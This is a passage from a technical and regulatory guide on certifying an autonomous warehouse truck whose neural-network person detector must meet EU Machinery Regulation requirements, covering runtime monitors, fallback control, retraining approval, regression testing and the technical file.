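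Dario and colleagues combined three monitors on a network that finds the runway in simulated landing pictures. The network made errors on 20% of 2,212 pictures. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating limits, another used the simple picture measurements, and the third examined the network's features. Together they caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected many pictures that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of all the pictures. The researchers concede that this is too many for a safety-critical system.

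### False alarms at ten decisions a second

The truck's network makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. If a novelty detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them and each alarm stops the truck, the truck makes 36 unnecessary stops an hour. At the 5% rate that researchers usually allow, the detector would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

A customer might tolerate one unnecessary stop per eight-hour shift, which allows one false alarm in 288,000 decisions. Raising the threshold that far can make the detector miss nearly all unfamiliar pictures. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for the detector to flag 84% of unfamiliar pictures at a 5% false alarm rate. It would then flag 33% of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and only 3% at one in 288,000. The manufacturer should therefore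 report the detection rate at the threshold the truck will use, because the rate measured at 5% false alarms can be much higher.

Engineers can reduce the number of stops by requiring three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. But a reflection on a wet floor lasts for many pictures, so the real improvement is much smaller. Waiting for two more pictures also takes 0.2 seconds, during which the truck travels another 0.3 metres at full speed.

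False alarms also affect the people who respond to them. If a dangerous unusual input occurs once in 1,000 hours and there are 36 false alarms an hour, a supervisor will deal with 36,000 false alarms for each real one. Most people would stop checking the alarms well before the real one occurred.

### Plausibility checks over time

Comparing successive pictures can reveal some of the network's errors. Someone walking at 2 metres per second moves 0.2 metres between pictures taken 0.1 seconds apart. If the network detects a person three metres ahead in one picture and nobody in the next, the person can't have left the aisle, and the control system should keep braking. An examiner can read this check because it is ordinary program code, but it doesn't help if the network never detects the person.

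The truck can also check the camera's pictures against its map and wheel sensors. The map shows where the racks are, so if the camera shows no rack where one should be, the lens may be dirty or the camera out of line. The wheel sensors show how fast the truck is moving, so a picture that stays the same while the wheels turn must be frozen.

Section 1.1.2 requires the manufacturer to enable users to test the safety functions, where applicable. For the truck, the manufacturer could supply a mannequin and a short test procedure for the start of each shift. If the truck doesn't brake for the mannequin, it stays out of service. The test would reveal a badly fogged lens, but not a network that has trouble only with visitors in costumes.

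### A conventional safeguard and shared failures

A laser scanner can detect an obstacle without recognising it, so unfamiliar objects pose no particular difficulty. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a low-cost version. A factory robot projects a laser stripe in front of itself, and a simple program triggers a response when an object interrupts the stripe. A learned classifier also identifies the object so that the robot can respond differently to different objects. The protection doesn't depend on the classifier being right, although it made no errors in the tests.

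The division of the truck's target assumes that the scanner misses only 1 in 1,000 of the demands that the camera misses. If the camera misses its permitted 5 demands in 10,000 and the scanner misses 10% of those instead, the combined miss rate is:

5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

That is 100 times the target, although the camera alone still meets its limit. In a warehouse, such shared failures could be caused by steam at a cold-store door or by dark, matt clothing, which reflects little light to either device. A fault in a shared power supply would switch off both, but the control system can easily detect that.

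Ordinary testing would need about 6 million demands to show that the overlap is small enough, and the manufacturer divided the target to avoid a test of that size. Engineers can look for shared failures by driving the truck through steam or past people in dark clothing. This may well reveal a problem, but finding none doesn't establish how often shared failures occur.

A monitor can also fail on the same inputs as the network. When Dario and colleagues added strong noise to the landing pictures, the network made errors on 82% of them. The monitor that used the network's features caught only 6% of these errors, apparently because the noise had disturbed the features too. Monitoring with simple picture measurements caught all of the errors, but only by rejecting every picture. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a picture that fools both the object detector and the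 second network in their monitor.

Using different sensors and models to detect the same hazard helps against unforeseen inputs. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes separate camera and laser channels for detecting people in orchards, and suggests not using the same neural network for both. Both channels feed a safety controller with performance level e. That rating covers only the controller's hardware and logic, so it doesn't show that either channel will detect a person.

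### A simple controller that takes over

After an alarm, the truck needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the network. One established design has an advanced controller for normal work, a simple safety controller, and logic that switches between them. Hodge and colleagues describe a version in which the switching logic repeatedly calculates which states the machine could reach in the next moments, and hands control to the safety controller if any of them is unsafe.

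The truck's safety controller could ignore the camera, rely on the scanner and limit the speed to 0.3 metres per second. The truck would also have a soft bumper with a switch that applies the brakes on contact. Braking at its usual 1 metre per second squared, the truck would stop within 4.5 centimetres, plus the distance it covers while the switch reacts. A thick bumper can absorb that distance. At the full speed of 1.5 metres per second, the truck would push a person for more than a metre.

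The handover has to come early enough for the machine to slow down, because the bumper gives poor protection until the speed has dropped. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second takes 1.2 seconds and about 1.1 metres. The switching logic can also only account for people a sensor has detected. If the camera and the scanner both miss someone, every state the logic calculates will look safe.

Hodge and colleagues also report on research robots that use large general-purpose models to work out a fallback during operation. This may suit a machine with many possible tasks. For the truck, it would bring back the original difficulty, because a manufacturer can assess a fixed fallback before sale but not a plan that a model produces later.

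### When stopping is itself hazardous

A safe state is a condition that poses no unacceptable risk and that the machine can stay in without the failed function. For the truck, this usually means standing still with the forks lowered.

Getting there can be dangerous. Suppose that the truck carries a stack of boxes 0.8 metres deep, with its centre of gravity 1.5 metres above the forks. If the boxes don't slide, the stack starts to tip forward when the braking exceeds

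9.8 × 0.4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.6 metres per second squared

where 0.4 metres is half the depth of the stack. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would shorten the braking distance from 1.1 metres to about 0.4, but the load might fall on the person whom the truck was trying to avoid. Section 1.2.1 requires particular attention to preventing held pieces from falling, and section 3.3.3 requires braking that is safe under every load, speed and gradient that the manufacturer allows.

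Remaining stationary can also be dangerous. A truck that stops in a fire door blocks the way out, and one that has trapped somebody against a rack must release them. Other machines have worse problems. If a robot arm holds a heavy part by suction, cutting the power may drop it. The rules on emergency stops take account of this, since the device must stop the hazardous process "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. Machines for which an emergency stop wouldn't lessen the risk are exempt. (These rules don't apply to the truck's driving, which comes under section 3.3.3 instead.)

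The manufacturer should therefore define several responses. A weak alarm from the novelty detector might only slow the truck, while an obstacle in the scanner's zone stops it. If the truck has to stop near a fire door, the safety controller could first move it slowly past the door, provided the scanner still works.

Restarting the truck also needs a plan. Under section 3.2.4, a supervisor may start the truck remotely only if they can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. If tape covers the camera, someone has to go and remove it first. Read literally, the section applies the same conditions to stopping the truck remotely, which is very unlikely to be intended.

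### Why the monitor's own failure rate is unknown

The manufacturer cannot reliably measure the novelty detector in the same way as the camera, because the rule of three requires tests that are typical of use, and nobody knows what a typical unforeseen input is. Suppose engineers collect 300 unusual objects and the detector flags all of them. By the rule of three, it misses fewer than 1% of objects like these, but the collection contains only objects the engineers thought of. Hodge and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the choice of unusual samples, and that there has been only limited work on verifying such detectors for safety-critical uses.

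An alarm also does not necessarily prevent an accident. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that equate unfamiliar inputs with unsafe ones. The truck may handle a new kind of forklift without difficulty but miss a person in an ordinary picture.

The manufacturer therefore shouldn't relax the camera's limit just because a monitor might catch some of the misses. If the monitor is itself a trained model that triggers the brakes, it is probably also a learned safety function. A notified body would then have to examine it too, on the broad reading of "self-evolving behaviour".

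### How an assessor can probe the defences

An outside assessor can test some inputs that the manufacturer didn't foresee, though not all of them. The assessor should keep these inputs secret until the day of the test, record which safeguard reacts, and measure how far the truck travels before it reaches a safe state.

1. **Withheld objects.** The assessor prepares a long list of unusual people and objects, such as someone carrying a ladder or sitting inside a large box, and draws 60 at random. If the truck would fail on 5% of the list, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 reveals it. The assessor should repeat the tests with the scanner disconnected, using mannequins instead of people, because the scanner may otherwise hide a weakness in the camera network.
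2. **Blocked sensors.** The assessor covers a quarter of the lens, then half, sprays it with water, smears it with grease and turns the camera by a few degrees. Complete darkness is the easy case. A thin film of grease may leave a picture that looks normal to the monitor although the network no longer detects people at a distance.
3. **Injected faults.** Engineers change the data between the camera and the network. They can add noise, delay each picture by half a second or repeat an old picture of an empty aisle. A novelty detector won't flag the old picture, because it is entirely familiar. The truck needs a time stamp or a counter on each picture to detect the fault.

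Moderate faults deserve the most attention. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of disturbance at three strengths. With one kind of blur at the highest strength, the network made errors on 41% of the pictures, and the monitor's simple picture measurements caught 70% of these errors. At the middle strength, the network made errors on 39% of the pictures, but the measurements caught only 16% of the errors. An assessor who tested only the highest strength would have thought the monitor was much more effective.

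If the truck fails a test with a particular object or fault and the manufacturer adds that object or fault to its data, the assessor has to repeat the test with different ones.

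## Assessing retraining and updates

When the manufacturer adds recordings and retrains the network, the truck gets a new model, and the old model's test results don't automatically apply to it. How much of the assessment the manufacturer has to repeat and who has to approve the change depend partly on whether the machine itself, the manufacturer or the customer makes the change.

### Learning during use

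A truck that learns during use adjusts its own neural network in the customer's warehouse. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation forbids such changes to settings or rules only where they "could lead to hazardous situations". For a gripper that only moves goods, an ordinary program can cap the force and speed, whatever the gripper learns. No such cap exists for the person detector, because almost any change to its parameters could make it miss somebody.

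The truck could test each update on stored recordings before using it, but some bad updates would pass. Suppose the network updates itself every night, one update in ten makes it dangerously worse, and the test lets 5% of the bad ones through. The chance that at least one bad update gets through within a year is then 84%. Each truck would also develop a different model, so the specimen the notified body examined would no longer represent the trucks in use. The manufacturer should therefore let the trucks collect recordings but not change their own detectors.

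Section 1.2.1 also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct a machine with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, to maintain its inherent safety. With a fixed model, the truck can keep the previous version in memory for a technician to restore within minutes. If a network has been slowly getting worse for months, someone first has to work out which saved copy is still good.

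### Changes by the manufacturer and the customer

The ban on dangerous changes mentions the machine and its operators but not the manufacturer. But Annex III defines operators broadly, to include people who install, adjust, maintain or repair a machine, so a manufacturer's technician who loads a new model on site may count as an operator. It would be odd if the ban covered that update but not the same update sent wirelessly. Manufacturers would do well to apply the same standard to both, especially since control systems must prevent hazardous situations in any case.

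Customers may want to adapt the truck by changing its map, adjusting the score threshold at which it brakes, or training the network on their own pictures. Section 1.2.1 requires the manufacturer to prevent such changes where they could create a hazard, so a warning in the manual is not enough. The manufacturer can lock the model and let customers adjust the threshold only within a range it has tested at both ends. The range needs a limit on the cautious side too, because a more cautious setting causes more false stops. A customer who needs a specially trained network can send recordings to the manufacturer, which then retrains and tests the network.

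### Records of versions and decisions

The European Union requires two kinds of record in section 1.2.1:

- **Software versions.** The control system must log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and the log must be available for five years after each upload. This applies to fixed models too.
- **Safety decisions.** Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must be able to record data on the decision-making of their software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for one year after collection.

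Section 1.2.1 does not specify how detailed the decision data must be. A truck making ten decisions a second for 4,000 hours a year makes 144 million decisions annually. Storing a time, a score and a version number at 20 bytes per decision would take about 3 gigabytes, while storing every uncompressed picture would take about 133 terabytes. A sensible compromise is to keep all the scores but only the pictures taken around stops, alarms and moments when the camera and scanner give conflicting results.

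Both records serve only to show the authorities that the machinery conforms, so a manufacturer that wants to use recordings for retraining should arrange that separately with the customer. The manufacturer should also keep every released model, because nobody can rerun the network on the pictures from an accident with only a version number.

### Protecting the model against corruption

Section 1.1.9 requires the truck to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information easily accessible at all times. The truck must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Digital signatures suit this purpose well. The manufacturer signs the file containing the network's parameters, and the truck refuses to load the file if any parameter has changed. A valid signature shows that the model came from the manufacturer, but it doesn't show that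 the model is good.

According to IBF Solutions, the guide chapter that the Commission's expert group approved in November 2026 covers section 1.1.9 and the version log. It leaves out the rules on learning, so manufacturers have official advice on recording a new model but not on whether a machine may create one.

A harmonised standard, EN 50742, is also in preparation. IBF Solutions reports that the electrotechnical standards body CENELEC started work on it in summer 2024. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) describes the draft's graded security levels. Level 1 covers accidental or low-effort interference. Level 2 covers deliberate manipulation by moderately capable attackers, and calls for authenticated access, integrity protection and traceability of relevant changes. A truck that receives models through a customer's network probably needs at least level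 2.

Beuster and colleagues also measured how such protection affects a wireless link between a sensor and its gateway. Authenticating the messages added only 0.36 milliseconds on average, but the longer messages reduced the number of safety devices that could share a radio track from four to two.

### When a change needs new approval

Two rules determine when retraining or an update requires a new assessment, and they treat planned changes differently. The first is the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3, which covers a physical or digital change after the sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Under Article 18, whoever makes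 such a change professionally takes on a manufacturer's duties and must assess the modified machine again.

The second rule is point 7.2 of Annex VII, which applies to designs that have passed type-examination.

| | Substantial modification | Annex VII, point 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A machine already on sale or in service | The approved design or its documentation |
| Who must act | Whoever makes the change | The manufacturer |
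| Changes the manufacturer planned | Excluded | Included |
| Threshold | More risk, and a need for new protective measures | The change may affect conformity or the certificate's conditions |
| Consequence | A new conformity assessment | Additional approval, added to the certificate |

The definition of substantial modification is easier to apply to a metal press than to a neural network. Making a press faster is clearly a substantial modification if the press then needs a different light curtain. But if a customer retrains the truck's detector and it misses ten times as many people, the customer may not add any protective device. The word "requires" suggests that a change counts if it makes a device necessary, even if nobody fits one. Otherwise customers could avoid the rule by leaving the danger unaddressed.

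Dealers face a lower threshold. Under Article 17, an importer or distributor takes on the manufacturer's duties if it modifies a product in a way that "might" affect compliance. A dealer who retrained the detector would almost certainly meet this condition.

A retraining that the manufacturer plans in advance falls outside the definition of substantial modification. But the original risk assessment should then cover it, because recital 32 extends that assessment to foreseen software updates, and the definition of a machine's "lifetime" includes digital modifications the manufacturer foresees. Even if the retraining was planned, every truck sold with the new model needs the additional approval under point 7.2, because retraining may affect how well the truck detects people. It is less clear whether point 7.2 also covers updates to trucks already sold, but the manufacturer would be unwise to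 load a model onto those trucks if it could not lawfully sell a new truck with that model.

### Approving planned changes in advance

Separate approval of every version can delay improvements. If the truck is slow to brake for people in dark raincoats, the old model stays in service while the notified body examines the new one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices that avoids this delay. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and the agency reviews them together. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains the procedure.

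A plan has three parts: a description of the changes; a protocol for developing, testing and installing them; and an assessment of their impact. The contents list of the previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the protocol into four parts. The table applies this structure to the truck, with invented values.

| Part of the plan | For the truck |
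|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retraining on new recordings of people, at most twice a year, with the same camera, network structure and operating limits |
| Protocol: data management | Recordings from at least ten warehouses, checked labels, and new test data for each version |
| Protocol: retraining | The same training program, started when complaints or measurements reveal a weakness |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | 10,600 new demands without a miss, and a comparison with the old model for each group of people |
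| Protocol: update procedures | A technician installs the model on five trucks first, and the old model stays in memory |
| Impact assessment | Fewer misses of people in raincoats, possible new misses of others, and the measures against them |

The manufacturer may produce two versions a year, and a certificate lasts at most five years, so the test allows for ten attempts. It therefore has 10,600 demands.

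A plan has to be narrow enough for a reviewer to judge it. The 2024 version of the FDA's guidance recommends a "limited number" of changes, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small change FDAs final predetermined change control plan PCCP guidance ditches ML* (2025). The manufacturer should specify whether each change is manual or automatic, when it will happen and how many of the installed devices will receive it. The current guidance explains when a change still needs a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. A plan for the truck would exclude a new camera, a higher speed or outdoor use.

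The idea is spreading beyond the United States. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance on predetermined change control plans. The guidance aims to harmonise the rules for software but does not address other changes (Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026)).

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar effect. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn after the sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. The Act's general definition of the term also excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, including retraining by the manufacturer.

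### Whether machinery law has room for a plan

Since July 2026, Article 43(4) has not applied directly to machinery, and the Commission's coming delegated acts don't have to reflect it. Those acts may bring in the AI Act's duty to describe planned changes, because that duty is part of the technical documentation. But they can only add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, so they cannot create an exception to point 7.2 of Annex VII. A truck manufacturer could therefore have to describe its planned changes without being excused from approval for any of them.

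A notified body might try to create an exception itself. Annex VII allows it to attach conditions to a certificate, so it could approve the first model together with a plan for later ones. The manufacturer could then argue that a model produced under the plan isn't a change to the approved design. But the body approves a design partly by examining a representative specimen, and no specimen of a future model exists. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)*, the May 2026 guidance from the coordination group of Europe's notified bodies for machinery, addresses learning systems but not retraining or planned changes.

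A plan would still save time under the existing rules. When a manufacturer reports a change, the notified body carries out only the tests necessary "in the light of the changes made" rather than a complete new examination. If the manufacturer and the notified body agree beforehand on the data, tests and acceptance rules, the body can concentrate on checking the results.

Full quality assurance, one of the alternatives to type-examination, gives manufacturers more freedom to retrain models. The notified body approves the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing, and Annex IX requires the manufacturer to report intended changes to that system. If the approved system already includes a retraining procedure, a new model produced by that procedure arguably doesn't change the system. The body audits the manufacturer periodically and can make unannounced visits with product tests.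 This is the closest equivalent in machinery law to an American plan, but a new detector could reach customers before any outsider has tested it.

### A regression test

A regression, which machine-learning researchers also call a negative flip, is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Engineers look for regressions by running both models on the same recordings and comparing the outputs.

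Suppose the truck's manufacturer has 200,000 recorded encounters that it didn't use to train either model. The old model misses 100 people and the new one misses 80.

| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model detects** | 199,850 | 50 |
| **Old model misses** | 70 | 30 |

The new model corrects 70 misses and introduces 50 new ones. If the two models were equally good and the encounters independent, a result at least this favourable to the new model would occur only about 4% of the time, so the overall improvement is probably real.

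But in the 2,000 recorded encounters with crouching people, misses rise from 2 to 42, so at least 40 of the 50 new misses are of crouching people. For everyone else, misses fall from 98 to 38.

Whether a manufacturer notices depends on its acceptance rule:

| Rule | Result for the new model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No more misses overall than before | 80 against 100 | Accept |
| More misses corrected than added | 70 against 50 | Accept |
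| Overall miss rate below 5 in 10,000, with 95% confidence | Below 4.8 in 10,000 | Accept |
| No new misses at all | 50 new misses | Reject |
| No group clearly worse than before | Crouching people: 42 against 2 | Reject |
| Every group below 5 in 10,000 | Crouching people: 210 in 10,000 | Reject |

The first two rules are equivalent, because corrected misses minus added misses always equals the difference between the two models' total misses. All three rules that accept the new model depend on the mix of people in the recordings, where only 1% of encounters involve crouching. Once that share exceeds about 1.5%, the new model misses more people overall than the old one. In a warehouse where workers crouch in 20% of encounters, the new model misses about 44 people in 10,000, compared with about 6 for the old model.

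Comparing the groups is better than rejecting every model with a new miss, which would also catch the problem but would block nearly every useful update. If the models were equally good at detecting crouching people, a change this bad would occur by chance less than once in ten billion tests.

Small regressions are harder to detect this way. If the new model repeated the old one's two misses of crouching people and added three more, chance would produce a result that bad one time in eight even if the models were equally reliable. A rule that rejects a model only for clear deterioration would accept this one. For groups at particular risk, the manufacturer should have to show that the new model meets the limit. If the model misses one crouching person, that takes about 9,500 encounters with crouching people. The 2,000 in this test are too few to show that either model meets the limit.

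Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one comparison. This is tolerable because a false alarm usually requires only more recordings of one group, whereas a missed regression can injure somebody.

These comparisons work only for groups that somebody has thought to label. An engineer should therefore also watch all 50 recordings of new misses. This takes perhaps an hour, and the engineer would soon notice how many show someone crouching.

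The choice of recordings can distort the test. If the trucks save only encounters in which the old model detected someone, the set contains none of its misses, and the new model can't score higher. If the engineers retrain on the old model's 100 misses, the new model will probably look better than it is. The encounters should come from sources that don't depend on the camera network, such as scanner logs and overhead cameras.

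Recordings also can't show how the truck would respond to the new model, because a truck that brakes earlier or later would take different pictures from that point on. If the new model needs three more pictures to detect a person, a truck at full speed travels another 0.45 metres before detection. The manufacturer should compare the two models' misses, detection times and false stops, and then stage some situations in which the new model must detect a person while controlling a real truck.

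### Small changes that add up

A series of updates can make the truck much worse even if each one passes a comparison with the version before it. Suppose the manufacturer accepts any model whose miss rate is at most 10% higher than its predecessor's. After ten updates, the rate could be 2.6 times the original.

One remedy is to compare every version with the one that the notified body approved. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a November proposal for autonomous robots, call this delta management. They treat the certified state as a region *B* and measure how far the current state *S*(*t*) lies from the nearest point in it:

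Δ(*t*) = distance from *S*(*t*) to *B*

Inside the region, the distance is zero. For the truck, the region could be set by a maximum miss rate for each group and each kind of lighting, and a maximum rate of false stops. Measuring behaviour in this way is more useful than comparing the networks' parameters, because two models with very different parameters can give nearly the same answers. For systems that keep learning, Eide and Holt propose measuring changes against an envelope approved in advance, as in the FDA's plans.

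Their scheme uses the worst confirmed result rather than the average, so the crouching people would stand out. Restrictions apply automatically when the machine's performance declines, but only a human review can lift them or extend what the machine may do. Any confirmed failure that leads to a new certification becomes a compulsory test case. Eide and Holt also measure changes in the surroundings. If a customer introduces new uniforms, for example, the remedy is to recertify the truck or revise its operating limits.

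Eide and Holt have not tested the method on real or simulated robots, which they describe as the method's most important gap. They also don't fully define the distance or give validated thresholds. A truck manufacturer can adopt the fixed reference point now, but has to set the permitted distances itself.

### Safety indicators after the sale

No regression test covers everything, so the manufacturer also needs to find out how the new model performs in use. Article 10 already requires some of this in the European Union. Manufacturers must test samples of machines on the market where the risks make it appropriate, and keep a register of complaints if necessary.

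*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) recommends safety performance indicators. Each indicator shows whether a particular claim in the manufacturer's safety argument still holds, whereas an ordinary performance figure shows how well a model does on average. The paper's example is an indicator for a person detector, which reports a violation when the detector misses a person in more than a set number of successive images, such as five. Engineers then look for the cause and, if necessary, update the system.

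On the truck, five pictures span half a second, in which it travels 0.75 metres at full speed. The truck may still detect the person in time, so the indicator is a useful early warning. But the misses can't all be counted from the camera network's output. A plausibility check can flag a person the network detected and then lost, but evidence of people it never detected has to come from the scanner, the bumper, an overhead camera or a worker's report.

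The indicators should use the same groups as the regression test. Suppose 100 trucks run the new model from the example, with two demands an hour each and the same mix of people as in the recordings. Across the fleet, camera misses fall from one every 10 hours to one every 12.5 hours, so an indicator for the total would show an improvement, but misses of crouching people rise from one every 500 hours to about one every 24 hours.

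Installing the new model on a few trucks first limits the harm but also delays the discovery of its errors. With five trucks, the new model would first miss a crouching person after about 480 hours on average, or six weeks of normal use. A faster and safer method is to run the new model on all 100 trucks without connecting it to the brakes, while the old model stays in control. The fleet would then record one new miss about every 20 hours.

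If the indicators give the manufacturer reason to believe that trucks already sold don't meet the requirements, Article 10 requires it to correct, withdraw or recall them immediately. If the trucks endanger people, it must also inform the national authorities. Restoring the previous model is often the quickest correction if that model doesn't have the weakness and still works with the rest of the truck's software.

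## Compiling the technical file and having it examined

By the time the truck is ready for sale, its manufacturer has a risk assessment, a target for the camera, a dataset, test results and a plan for retraining. The technical file has to connect these so that somebody who took no part in the work can judge whether the truck is safe. An incomplete file is an infringement even if no truck has ever hurt anyone. Under Article 46 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a member state that finds the file incomplete must order the manufacturer to complete it, and must restrict sales or recall the trucks if it remains incomplete.

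### What Annex IV requires

Part A of Annex IV lists 15 items, from (a) to (o):

- a full description of the machine and its intended use, with drawings, circuit diagrams and explanations (a, c, d)
- the risk assessment, including the requirements that apply, the protective measure for each and the risks that remain (b)
- the harmonised standards that the manufacturer followed, or the other specifications it used instead (e, f)
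- the results of calculations, inspections and tests, including tests on components (g, o)
- the measures that keep production in line with the design (h, l)
- the instructions, and the declarations for products built into the machine (i, j, k)
- the source code or programming logic of safety software, for authorities that need it (m), and a description of the data and testing behind safety functions that depend on sensors (n)

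This list is a minimum, and it fits a machine like a metal press better than it fits a neural network. It does not mention the trained model, the recordings or the tests that earlier versions failed. But Annex IV opens with a general requirement that the file specify how the manufacturer ensures that the machine meets the requirements. For the truck's person detector, it is hard to see how a file could do that without at least identifying the exact model and the recordings used to test it.

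The manufacturer must keep the file for at least ten years after the truck goes on sale. Keeping the test recordings for as long as data protection law allows would be sensible, because they are needed to repeat the test after an accident.

### Claims, evidence and outside checks

The table lists the main claims the truck's manufacturer must support, with the relevant items of Annex IV in brackets. In the last column, "routine" means laboratories already do such checks on conventional machines, and "uncommon" means the check is possible but few people do it. "No accepted method" means an examiner can run tests, but no agreed procedure defines when the result is good enough.

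| Claim | Document | Evidence | How an outsider could check it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck stops within 1.9 metres of detecting a person | Brake test report (g) | Measurements at full load and speed | Repeat the measurements | Routine |
| A broken camera cable stops the truck | Failure analysis and circuit diagrams (b, c) | Tests with cables removed | Pull out a cable | Routine |
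| Every truck runs the tested model | Production measures (h, l) | Digital signature on the model file | Compare the signature on a truck with the one in the file | Routine |
| The controller brakes hard enough at every speed and load | Calculations (g) | Mathematical proof and a model of the brakes | Repeat the proof with a second tool | Uncommon |
| The operating limits match real warehouses | Risk assessment (b) | Site visits and counts of demands | Visit customers and count again | Uncommon |
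| The test recordings cover the operating limits | Description of the data (n) | Collection log and table of combinations | Search samples for gaps | Uncommon |
| The labels are right | Label audit (g) | Second labeller and overhead camera | Relabel a random sample | Uncommon |
| The camera misses at most 5 demands in 10,000 | Test report (g) | 6,000 demands without a miss | Stage new demands in another warehouse | Uncommon |
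| That limit is strict enough | Risk assessment (b) | Calculation from performance level d | Repeat the calculation and question its use for a learned function | No accepted method |
| The camera and scanner rarely fail together | Risk assessment and tests (b, g) | Camera tests in situations that the scanner misses | Try steam, dark clothing and other shared causes | No accepted method |
| The truck copes with unforeseen inputs | Test report (g) | Results for the novelty detector and the fallback | Present objects that the manufacturer hasn't seen | No accepted method |

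The uncommon checks mostly need time, access and somebody who understands the statistics. The last three rows are harder, because the examiner can show that a claim is false but has no agreed way to confirm it. For example, the claim about unforeseen inputs fails if the truck runs into a mannequin under a tarpaulin, but stopping for all 60 unusual objects on the examiner's list would not confirm it, because that is only one test and its relevance is uncertain.

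### The safety argument

A list of documents doesn't explain why they add up to a safe truck. A safety argument does this by dividing one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. A short version for the truck might look like this:

- **Main claim:** within the operating limits, the truck fails to brake for at most 5 people in 10 million demands.
  - **Claim 1:** the scanner misses at most 1 demand in 1,000.
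    - *Evidence:* the supplier's data and tests with people leaning into the aisle.
  - **Claim 2:** of the demands that the scanner misses, the camera misses at most 5 in 10,000.
    - *Evidence:* 6,000 such demands without a miss, the label audit and the table of combinations.
  - **Claim 3:** whenever either device detects a person in time, the truck stops in time.
    - *Evidence:* brake measurements and the proof for the controller.
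  - **Claim 4:** the trucks on sale match the one tested.
    - *Evidence:* signatures and production checks.

The argument also has to explain why the main claim follows from the narrower ones. Here the miss rates in claims 1 and 2 multiply to give 5 in 10 million, and claims 3 and 4 carry the result over to the trucks that customers buy. (A complete argument would also reserve part of the allowance for brake and hardware failures.)

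Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act mentions safety arguments, but Locherer and colleagues consider them the missing link between the law and the work of a notified body. They report that two documents on AI and safety, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, already call for such an argument. In their proposal, a good argument has four characteristics:

- The team builds it during development, with tools and methods that others have already qualified.
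- Its claims are precise enough to measure.
- An outsider can understand and check its models and assumptions.
- The chain from the main claim to the evidence has no gaps.

An examiner should then be able to judge the truck without testing the complete system from scratch. Locherer and colleagues also recommend simple models and small networks, because outsiders can check them more easily. They concede that small companies may struggle with the cost, since the savings come from reusing tools and evidence across many products. They base the proposal on an analysis of the two laws and earlier work on safety arguments, not on a trial with a notified body. Two of the four researchers work for ifm electronic, a sensor manufacturer that would benefit from faster certification.

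The main objection to safety arguments is that they can persuade without being sound. The definition that Locherer and colleagues quote requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but a well-written argument may be compelling and comprehensible without being valid. Suppose the manufacturer changes claim 2 slightly, so that it covers all demands instead of only those that the scanner misses. The new claim is true and the evidence for it is excellent, but the main claim no longer follows, because steam or dark clothing may cause both devices to miss the same person. If the scanner also missed every person that the camera missed, the truck would fail on 5 demands in 10,000, a thousand times as often as a reader of the argument would expect.

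An examiner who checked each box separately would find nothing wrong. Locherer and colleagues see an advantage in letting an examiner investigate claims, arguments and evidence in isolation. This saves time, but to find this mistake the examiner has to look at how the claims combine.

Small doubts also add up. If the main claim depends on 20 narrower ones, and the examiner is 95% sure of each, the examiner can be only 36% sure that all 20 are true, assuming the doubts are independent. At 99% each, the figure is 82%. A reader who finds every page convincing can easily end up far more confident than that.

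The manufacturer chooses what goes into the argument, so it helps to require unfavourable evidence too: how many versions failed the test, which recordings the team discarded and why, and which groups had the worst results. The examiner could also ask an engineer from outside the team to argue that the truck will hit somebody within a year, and see which claims the engineer attacks. These steps make it harder to hide a weakness, but the argument can still omit a hazard nobody on either side has thought of.

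### Three routes to a certificate

If the truck's detector counts as "self-evolving", Article 25(2) gives the manufacturer three routes, all of which involve a notified body. Whether it does count is still disputed, but the Commission told industry in April 2025 that the deciding point is whether a machine's reaction is predictable (European Commission, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2025).

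| Route | What the notified body examines | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Type-examination, followed by the manufacturer's own production control (Annexes VII and VIII) | The design documents and a specimen | Series production of one design |
| Full quality assurance (Annex IX) | The system for design, production and testing, with the file for one model of each category | A manufacturer with many designs or frequent new models |
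| Unit verification (Annex X) | Each individual machine | A single machine built to order |

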